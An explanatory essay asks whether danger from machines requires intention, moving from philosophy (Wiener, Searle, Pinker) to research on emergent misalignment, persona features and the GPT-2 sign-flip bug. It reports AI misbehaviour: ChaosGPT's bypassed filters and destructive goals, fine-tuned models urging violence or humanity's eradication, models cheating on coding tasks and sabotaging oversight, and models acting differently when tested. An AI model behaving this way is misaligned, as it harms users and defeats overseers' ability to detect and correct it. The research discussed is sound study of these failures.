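# Malice, Indifference or Malfunction: Does Danger from Machines Require Intention?

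## What is in dispute: malice, indifference and malfunction

Many researchers and public figures believe that advanced computing, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, could do harm on a very large scale, but they disagree about what would cause it. Some expect machines that want to hurt people. Others expect machines that pursue goals without regard for people, or machines and networks that malfunction. A remedy for one of these may be useless against another. For example, better sensors can prevent some malfunctions but would not stop a hostile machine, and even a well-meaning machine can have a broken sensor.

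Suppose an automated system runs a town's waterworks, and one night it shuts the main valve, cutting off the town's water. It may have done so because it seeks to harm the residents. It may have the job of keeping a factory's cooling tanks full, and the town's supply was the easiest water to take. Or a contamination sensor may have stuck at a high reading, and the controller shut the valve as it does at every high reading. The town loses its water in all three cases, so the loss alone doesn't reveal the cause.

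### The terms

An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is best explained by its goals and the information it uses to pursue them. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting behaviour this way the intentional stance.) *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea testable by proposing that an agent would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a water pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. A thermostat would not adapt either if an engineer rewired its heater to cool the room, and would still switch the heater on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The paper therefore counts the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

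An *intention* is a goal or plan that guides what a system does. Whether it must also be conscious is part of the dispute. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) leaves consciousness aside and defines intention by the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as content with some other action, had that action also been certain to bring the outcome about. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. He does intend to get the money, because he would not set the fire if he were sure to be paid without it.

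*Malevolence* means valuing harm to others for its own sake, so that the agent seeks the harm even when this sets back its other aims. *Indifference* means giving others' interests no weight, so that the agent harms them whenever this helps it reach its goal. In a *malfunction*, the harm comes from the way a mechanism works or breaks, not from any goal of the system.

Intention is different from malevolence, though the two are easily confused. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints two well-known cases by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber kills children to frighten the enemy population into giving up. Strategic Bomber destroys a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill the same children. The deaths are a means for Terror Bomber and an expected side effect for Strategic Bomber, and on the common-sense view only Terror Bomber intends them. Yet neither man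 needs to hate children. *Intention Character and Double Effect* similarly distinguishes a "malevolent killer", who kills out of hatred, from a "mercenary killer", who kills for money, and adds that the mercenary's motive does nothing to justify the murder. A machine could likewise intend to harm people as a step towards something else, without malevolence.

### A simple model

A short formula puts these attitudes on one scale. Let G stand for how well the system's own goal fares, and H for human welfare. The system picks whatever action makes

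G + wH

as large as possible, where w is the weight it gives to people. If w is negative, the system is malevolent, because it counts a loss to people as a gain. If w is zero, it is indifferent. If w is positive, it cares.

Economists have used such formulas for human beings. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine 1998) applies one to the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts the remainder or rejects the deal, leaving both with nothing. In the basic version of the model, each player adds to his own payoff the other player's payoff times a coefficient *a* between −1 and 1. He is altruistic if *a* is positive, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is negative. A selfish player should accept even one dollar. If the other player demands $9, accepting is worth 1 + 9*a* and rejecting is worth zero, so a player rejects the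 deal if *a* is below −1/9. This is malevolence in the strict sense, because he gives up a dollar to deprive someone else of nine.

The basic version did not fit the data. If people were as spiteful as the rejections implied, the players who moved first should have demanded much more than they did. Levine got a better fit by letting the weight w that each player puts on the other's payoff depend on how kind or spiteful he believes the other to be. So w need not be a fixed trait, and some of what looks like spite may be a response to other people's spite.

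In the waterworks example, full cooling tanks might be worth 20 points to the system. Shutting off the town's water subtracts 1 point and pumping from the river subtracts 3, while the town loses 10 points if its water is shut off. An indifferent system scores 19 for shutting off the town and 17 for using the river, so it shuts off the town for a gain of two points. If w, the weight on the town's welfare, is −0.5, the town's loss adds 5 points to the first score, and the scores are 24 and 17. If w is 0.3, the loss subtracts 3 points, the scores are 16 and 17, and the system pumps from the river.

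A system with w at 0.1 does care about people, but it still shuts off the town, because that option scores 18 and the river scores 17. With these values, any weight below 0.2 gives the same result. Care therefore protects people only if its weight is large enough to offset what the system gains by harming them, and no one can say how large that is without first deciding how to measure a town's need for drinking water against a factory's need for cooling water.

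The stuck sensor falls outside this scale. A goal for the controller, such as "keep the valve shut while the reading is high", would only restate the wiring diagram. A case is a malfunction when no choice of G and w explains the behaviour better than a description of the mechanism does.

Agents can malfunction too. A system with a generous w might read the stuck sensor, infer that the water is poisonous and shut the valve to protect the town. The fault would be the reason people came to harm, even though the system acted on its goal. Ward and colleagues use a human case to show how much intention depends on belief. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but on the way he loses control of his car because he is nervous and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend that death.

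### Telling the causes apart

An investigator cannot tell from the dry taps whether the cause was malice, indifference or malfunction, and so has to change the situation and watch what the system does next. Two especially useful changes are blocking the harmful route and making a harmless route as easy as the harmful one.

| Why the town lost its water | The valve jams open | River water becomes as cheap as the town's, or slightly cheaper | Engineers replace the sensor |
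|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolence | The system looks for another way to hurt the town, such as stopping the pumps | It still cuts off the town | No change |
| Indifference | It looks for other water and goes to the river | It leaves the town alone | No change |
| Malfunction | The controller repeats its command to a valve that no longer moves | No change | The valve opens |

In the numerical example, a 1-point penalty for using river water gives the indifferent system a tie at 19, and any smaller penalty makes it choose the river over cutting off the town. The system with w at 0.1 already chooses the river when the penalty is 1 point. The malevolent system still scores 24 for cutting off the town, and would do so even if there were no penalty for using the river. Mild malevolence is harder to detect because, with w at −0.05, the harm adds only half a point to the system's score. A slightly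 larger reduction in the penalty would make that system choose the river, and it would then look indifferent.

Blocking the route is not enough by itself. Suppose the system cuts off the town so that the residents will move away and stop drawing on the reservoir. It gives their welfare no weight, but it needs them to suffer. If the valve jams, it will stop the pumps, just as a malevolent system would. The two would behave differently only if cheap river water were available. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff offers a further check in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, where he holds that an agent intends an effect if the action would have failed, at least in part, had the effect not come about. If every household had turned out to have a full tank in the cellar, a plan to drive the residents out or to make them suffer would have failed, but a plan to fill the factory's tanks would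 still have worked.

Researchers have run tests of this kind on trained software. In the video game CoinRun, the player must collect a coin. One program was trained on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the program, it kept running to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. They do ascribe that intention to another program, which had trained with coins in many places and changed course to get the coin.

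The same paper warns against reading the definition naively. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, GPT-4 intended to teach people about explosives, because its behaviour changed once the user was said to have that knowledge already. It more probably refused because the added remark made the nature of the request obvious, since changing one fact in a prompt usually changes several.

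The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make this point in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) using the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sends a runaway train away from five people and towards one. The person who pulls it does not intend the one death, because he would have pulled it even if that person had survived. The model can reach this verdict only if it treats the train's path and the death as separate facts. Similarly, an investigator who records only "water moved from town to factory" cannot ask whether the system intended to deprive the town or to supply the factory.

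A capable system might also notice the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds that AI models distinguish test settings from real use more often than before. A malevolent system that noticed the test could take the river water for as long as the investigators were watching.

### Between malice and accident

Criminal law has long distinguished degrees of fault between malice and accident. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 set out four, and most US states use this classification, according to the institute's site, The ALI Adviser. A person acts *purposely* if the harm is his "conscious object", *knowingly* if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow, and *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. He acts *negligently* if he should have been aware of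 such a risk but was not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The drafters meant these terms to replace older ones such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*.

A human engineer at the waterworks could fit any of the four categories. She acts purposely if she shuts the valve to make the residents suffer or to make them leave, since the Code does not require her to want the harm for its own sake. She acts knowingly if she shuts it to fill the factory's tanks, certain that the town will lose its water. She acts recklessly if she runs the reservoir down and hopes for rain, aware that it may not come. She acts negligently if it never occurs to her to check a sensor that any competent engineer checks every month.

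Indifference in the G + wH model thus corresponds mostly to knowledge and recklessness, and the law treats neither as an accident. Under the Code, recklessness is enough when a statute does not specify a grade. Duff discusses a Mr Barrett, who blew up a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett did not act in order to kill, and his plan would not have failed if everyone had lived. A court still convicted him of murder, reasoning that he must have known the bomb was likely to cause death. In Duff's view, if Barrett was certain that people would die, he brought about their deaths intentionally without intending them, because the deaths gave him a reason to stop and he went ahead.

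The grades do not transfer easily to machines. "Conscious object", "aware" and "consciously disregards" all describe a mind, and it is disputed whether machines have anything like one. None of the grades applies to a stuck sensor. Any fault lies with the people who built, bought or maintained the waterworks.

### Four positions and a further danger

Writers take four positions on whether danger from machines requires intention. The first is that machines have no motives of their own and so cannot turn against people. The second is that machines could become hostile and seek to harm people, as people sometimes seek to harm each other. The third is that machines need not be hostile to be dangerous, because a capable system that gives people no weight will harm them whenever they are in its way. The fourth is that a catastrophe does not require an agent, because faults, or the interaction of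 many people, firms and machines, could cause one.

People who misuse machines are a further source of danger, whichever of these views is right. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats malicious use as a category of its own, beside competitive races, organisational accidents and "rogue AIs". One of its examples fits the formula almost exactly. In 2022 researchers took a drug-design program that steered away from toxic molecules and altered it to reward toxicity, which amounted to reversing a sign. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, lists misuse and crime among the risks already more pronounced in actual incidents.

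Official vocabulary does not always match these definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions. It would therefore count an indifferent machine that escaped its operators while skilfully pursuing its goal as malfunctioning, though under the definitions above the machine would be working well.

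The most basic disagreement is about what makes a system an agent, and whether describing it as having goals is ever more than a convenience. A related dispute is whether such descriptions help people understand machines already in use, such as self-driving vehicles and automated trading programs, or only hide how those machines work. There is also a factual dispute about whether current AI models, when they go wrong, are pursuing a wrong goal, running risks they have recognised, or merely behaving inconsistently.

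Another question is whether a catastrophe needs an agent, and so whether building systems without goals would remove the danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise much of the literature for assuming an agent. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost all treat AI as a stand-alone "autonomous" agent and leave out the chips, money, institutions and politics on which it depends. Their search terms included "rogue AI", which would tend to turn up papers about agents, so the proportion may be lower in the wider debate. The last question is whether anyone can deserve blame for a harm that neither a person nor a machine intended.

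## The view that machines have no motives and so cannot turn on us

In 1960 Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, argued that machines have no will of their own. He was replying to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Taddeo and Floridi (2018) trace the ethical debate about AI as a new form of agency to the 1960s and cite both men's articles.

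### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Science, May 1960) attacked the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. Wiener's main counterexample came from checkers, a game for which Samuel had written IBM's leading program. A learning program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but not the weights it used to win.

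Wiener thought machines could be dangerous without hating people. He worried that a machine would carry out the purpose its owners had given it when they really wanted something else, and would work too fast for them to notice in time. A bottle factory programmed to maximise output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that had trained on war games and then controlled the button in a real war. The machine might win by the rules of the game but destroy the country if those rules did not match what the country wanted.

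Samuel replied in Science that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the same line. Samuel argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

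The two men disagreed less than it seems. Samuel's account fits the bottle factory, where the owner intends to make bottles, the machine adds no will of its own, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel was right that nothing came out of the checkers program that he had not put in, in the sense that he wrote the learning procedure, but he did not know what the procedure would produce, and safety depends on knowing that. A programmer who writes rules for deriving new aims may not know which aims will follow.

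Wiener had once sounded much like Samuel, writing in an earlier paper that the danger from machines was that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. Samuel (1981) quoted this with approval in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, in which he also called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". The complaint is fair as a point about blame, but it offers little reassurance, because a fast and powerful machine that embodies human mistakes can make their effects much worse.

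### Searle's argument

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) gave the no-motives view a more explicit defence. In October 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the main passages in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. They amount to this argument:

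1. If people fear that a superintelligence will destroy them out of malice, the malicious motivation must be real for the fear to be justified.
2. Nothing has real motivation without consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will rise up and kill people "all by themselves".

Searle's support for the third premise goes back to his 1980 Chinese room argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back correct answers without understanding any of the Chinese. A computer does what the man does, Searle argued, so running a program is not enough to produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the argument does not directly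 support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness. One could hold, for example, that a robot had the consciousness and desires of a dog but understood no language.

Searle also did not rule out conscious machines altogether. The Hedgehog Review (2014) describes his comparison between an artificial heart, which pumps blood, and a computer model of a heart, which does not. Likewise, a machine that duplicated what the brain does to cause consciousness might one day be conscious. The third premise therefore covers only machines that do no more than run programs.

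Searle granted that such machines can be deadly. He wrote that it is easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human they recognise. He also accepted that consciousness doesn't matter for flying aeroplanes, driving cars or winning at chess, where the right behaviour is enough. But he denied that computers could be motivated by their own beliefs and desires to kill people.

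### Häggström's reply

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument but still rejects the conclusion that machines cannot turn on us. He starts from Searle's admission that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain computational structures that correspond to the brain processes behind real beliefs and desires. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires, where "z" stands for zombie, the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience.

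A human being can form new desires, including the desire to wipe out humanity. If the duplicate could not form the corresponding z-desire, it would not duplicate human behaviour. Searle therefore has to accept that it can form this z-desire or take back his admission.

For readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched, Häggström turns to chess programs. A chess program assigns a value to the position at the end of each line of play it calculates, using a formula with many adjustable numbers. It tunes these numbers by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that seem to win. It may come to give a high value to positions with both rooks on the c-file and certain pawn structures. It then tends to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. It has formed a z-desire to double its rooks and makes a z-decision to do so, and its opponent loses even though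 the desire is only a z-desire.

Häggström then applies the prefix to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will try to stop it and decides to wipe them out first. Searle would have to call this only a z-decision, arising from a z-desire and a z-understanding of what people will do. But Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine couldn't form this z-desire if today's chess programs can form z-desires without supervision.

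The brain duplicate could behave malevolently, and not merely with indifference, because it perfectly reproduces human behaviour and some people are malevolent. The chess program is much less alarming, but it exists, and it shows that software can acquire aims its programmers did not foresee. Neither example shows that a machine is likely to turn on people. The program's preference for the c-file serves a goal it had from the start and affects only the board, whereas a machine that threatened humanity would need to understand people and be able to act against them. Häggström has shown only that a lack of consciousness would not prevent a machine from turning on people, which is enough to refute Searle.

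Searle might answer, as Samuel did, that the program's new aims are not its own because they derive from the goal its programmers set. But then the plan to wipe out humanity would belong to the paperclip manufacturer, even though the manufacturer never had such a plan and would die if it were carried out.

### Behaviour and the meaning of "motive"

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, also disagrees with Searle, arguing that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not anything conscious is behind it. He notes that Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe because any computer that drives a car can hurt people. He also lists dangers that require no malice. A system might delude itself about what it observes, or alter the source of the approval it works for, for example by modifying the people who give it. People competing with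 each other might also use powerful systems carelessly.

MIRI objects that Searle was not answering Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious, and in a footnote he calls the question of "true intentionality" seemingly irrelevant to his book's concerns. Searle mentions neither passage. He says that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. Anyone in that position would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at this, not whether it meets a definition of "chess player".

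One can agree with Searle about minds and still think he asks the wrong question. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle criticised in the same review, wrote to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know anything and are "no cleverer than a toaster". Yet they outperform people at more and more tasks, largely because the world has become an environment that suits them. Floridi thinks the pressing problem is what this environment enables them to do.

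Searle's argument depends mostly on its first premise, which looks convincing only because "motivation" can mean two things. If it means conscious desire, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is false, since a machine without conscious desires can still select actions that kill people. If it means whatever steers behaviour towards some outcomes and away from others, the first premise is reasonable, but the second is false, because an unconscious chess program has motivation in this sense. No single meaning of "motivation" makes both premises true, as the argument requires.

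The conclusion therefore fails if "motive" means only what steers behaviour. The formula G + wH does not refer to consciousness, so a waterworks system with a negative w would cut off the town's water whether or not it felt hatred. Searle may still be right that a computer cannot feel hatred or enjoy cruelty, and this could matter a great deal for whether a machine deserves blame or can suffer.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

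Searle died in September 2025, after chatbots had made his question practical for millions of people. That November, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) used the Chinese room and his work on intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, to distinguish human thought from what AI does.

Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute takes a similar view of language models but draws the opposite conclusion about danger. In *AI and World Models* (2026), he writes that a language model does not feel, believe, understand or prefer anything. He considers "digital electronics" a complete account of what happens inside the computer. The model produces phrases such as "I feel" because they are common in its training data. People instinctively attribute a mind to anything that can hold a conversation, and Worden thinks this mistake is dangerous. Ned O'Gorman made much the same point in a 2014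 Hedgehog Review essay on Searle, in which he worried less about intelligent machines than about people who treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires.

Worden's appeal to electronics would also rule out motives in people. A complete account of the events in a brain might mention only chemistry and electrical signals, yet people have beliefs and preferences. To treat machines differently, he would need a further argument, such as Searle's claim that brains have causal powers that programs lack.

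Worden's case for danger does not depend on that point. He compares a language model to a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, it works in those 120 cases and may fail in the next. Engineers trust a pocket calculator because they have a simple theory of how it works, and Worden thinks no such theory is possible for a network with billions of connections. That claim is probably too strong, since physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. But engineers do not yet have such a theory for language models, so good test results are limited evidence of safety.

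Worden would enclose the model in a separate control system that can veto harmful outputs. How strong this system must be depends on whether the model has motives in the behavioural sense. Any controls have to catch the model's errors, but a model that steers towards a goal may also search for ways round the controls. Worden denies that language models have preferences, but he also writes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, can train an AI "to seek the goal of winning the game". So his denial does not settle what kind of controls language models need.

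### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have defended a different claim, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Their claim is about which goals machines will have, so unlike Searle, they do not need to deny that machines can have goals.

Pinker made this case on Edge.org at about the time of Searle's review, in a passage that MIRI quotes. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Despots and serial killers, he argued, get their urges from natural selection, which shaped the brains of one species of primate. An engineered mind need not have the same urges, and Pinker said that people who expect them are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself.

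This is a good argument against assuming that clever machines will be power-hungry by nature. In the formula, it removes one reason to expect a negative w but gives no reason to expect a positive one. A system that gives people no weight may harm them without wanting to rule them. MIRI agrees with Pinker that intelligence and final goals are separate, but replies that very different final goals can call for similar means, such as acquiring resources and removing threats.

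MIRI also compares advanced AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. But natural selection shaped invasive species to survive and spread, and Pinker argues that machines lack this history, which weakens the comparison. MIRI itself warns against expecting AI to make decisions by the same criteria as animals.

People can also give a machine the goal of dominating others. Wiener's war machine has no primate ancestors and no urge to rule, but its task is to defeat an enemy. A company might similarly train a system to take as much of a market as possible. Pinker's argument about where human ambition comes from does not apply when people assign the goal.

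## The view that machines could be hostile

Pinker's argument doesn't rule out people giving machines hostile goals. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed its safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets meant to influence people, but it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread. Those were the limits of a 2023 model, so its failure is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with the same instructions.

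Some people do want destruction on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world and so released poison in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Samuel would say, fairly, that the malice here belongs to the people and not to the machine. But a capable machine could keep pursuing the goal after its makers had died or changed their minds.

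A machine could be deliberately designed to be hostile, but it could also become hostile in other ways. A programming error could reverse a good goal, training data could teach the machine to act like a villain, and conflict with other agents could make spiteful behavior advantageous.

### A goal turned upside down

In 2019 OpenAI accidentally trained a language model to write the worst text it could. As Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain, they were teaching GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. From these choices the researchers built a reward model, a second program that predicts how much the labellers would like a text. GPT-2 then adjusted itself to make

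R = r − β log(π/ρ)

as large as possible. Here r is the predicted liking, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term, whose strength β sets, is a penalty for drifting away from ordinary English. Without it, the model produced strings of cheerful nonsense.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward R and the penalty for drifting away from ordinary English. Flipping only the sign of R would normally have produced gibberish, because R includes the penalty, so a model that maximises −R gains by drifting. The second flip restored the penalty, so the model in effect maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), which meant writing fluent text that people would dislike as much as possible.

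The labellers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. A bug had reversed the sign of the reward, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggests a safeguard like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any labeller halt the training.

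The cause was simply a malfunction, yet the conduct looked malicious. Most faults make a machine worse at everything, but this one left the model's command of English intact and reversed what the model used it for. In the formula G + wH, w became negative while everything else kept working. A reward model that accurately captures people's preferences is also an accurate guide to what they would hate, so better knowledge of human values doesn't protect against this kind of error.

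Any hostility lay more in the training process than in the finished model. If someone had filtered out explicit text during training, the process would have trained the model to produce whatever the reward model rated next lowest. Once training stopped, the model had only a tendency to write one kind of text. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat is similar, since it adapts only if one counts its designers as part of the system.

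### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered that a language model could become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task that had nothing to do with malice towards people. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model a further, shorter course of training) on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

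In the control condition, Betley and colleagues kept the same vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on this version largely stayed well behaved. The code was nearly identical in both conditions, so it cannot have caused the misbehavior by itself. The assistant's apparent intention did differ, since it was helping a teacher in the control condition and slipping a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program in the original one.

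The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Training on the same code written for a security course, which served as the control, does not always lead to fewer misaligned answers. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course versions 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf found that the first step of training pushed the model towards misaligned answers harder on insecure code than on the same code for a course, as expected, but the difference was small and did not show in what the models later wrote.

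Training on material other than code can also produce the broad effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously absurd advice.

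Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, where the model has no bad examples to copy and receives only a score for each answer. A score carries little information, so it is hard to see how it could teach a model malice from scratch. They suggest that the scores drew out something the model already contained. More ordinary training had milder results. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they did deceive and sabotage oversight more.

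### A villain already in the model

One explanation is that language models learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and doing this well requires being able to imitate its characters, including the wicked ones. Later training makes a model answer as a helpful assistant, but training on harmful answers may then shift it towards imitating a villain.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning that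 some models wrote out before answering.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a model without that fine-tuning the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal activity over the response therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. He repeated this in four unrelated subject areas, including code, and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions, with 657 times the overlap expected from random directions.

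Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had not been harmfully fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked the harmful lesson altogether and not only its spread to other subjects. All the measurements also come from one model.

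Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of the villain in four other models. They first identified features that cause misalignment. Strengthening one of them, which responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode, made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Because the models' training data is secret, they then searched one million web documents as a stand-in for it. The texts that activated such features most had recurring themes of villainous characters, domination and harmful agency.

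But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on these human-written texts, the models did not reliably become misaligned. They did when a language model had first turned the same content into questions and answers. This may be because stories teach a model what villains are like, while questions and answers teach it how the assistant itself behaves. The researchers conclude more cautiously that the structure of the text, or phrasing typical of language models, plays an important role.

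### Evidence against a single evil persona

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that a model fine-tuned on harmful data often appears misaligned by some measures but not by others. This suggests that fine-tuning does not simply replace the assistant with a villain. They fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data, asked each version 350 questions, and had it choose which of two descriptions, one of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, fitted it better.

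| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues also showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to have written. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when the answer was very harmful.

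A hostile and deceptive model would also claim to be good, so these self-descriptions do not rule out hostility. But a preliminary analysis of the models' internals suggested that they encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently. This fits the explanation that the two are unconnected habits at least as well as it fits the explanation that the models are lying.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue more directly against the idea of an evil persona. They measured how close 822 real user prompts were to the harmful training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The pattern was almost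 absent in models without the harmful training and in models only prompted to act as an evil character.

Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. When they identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

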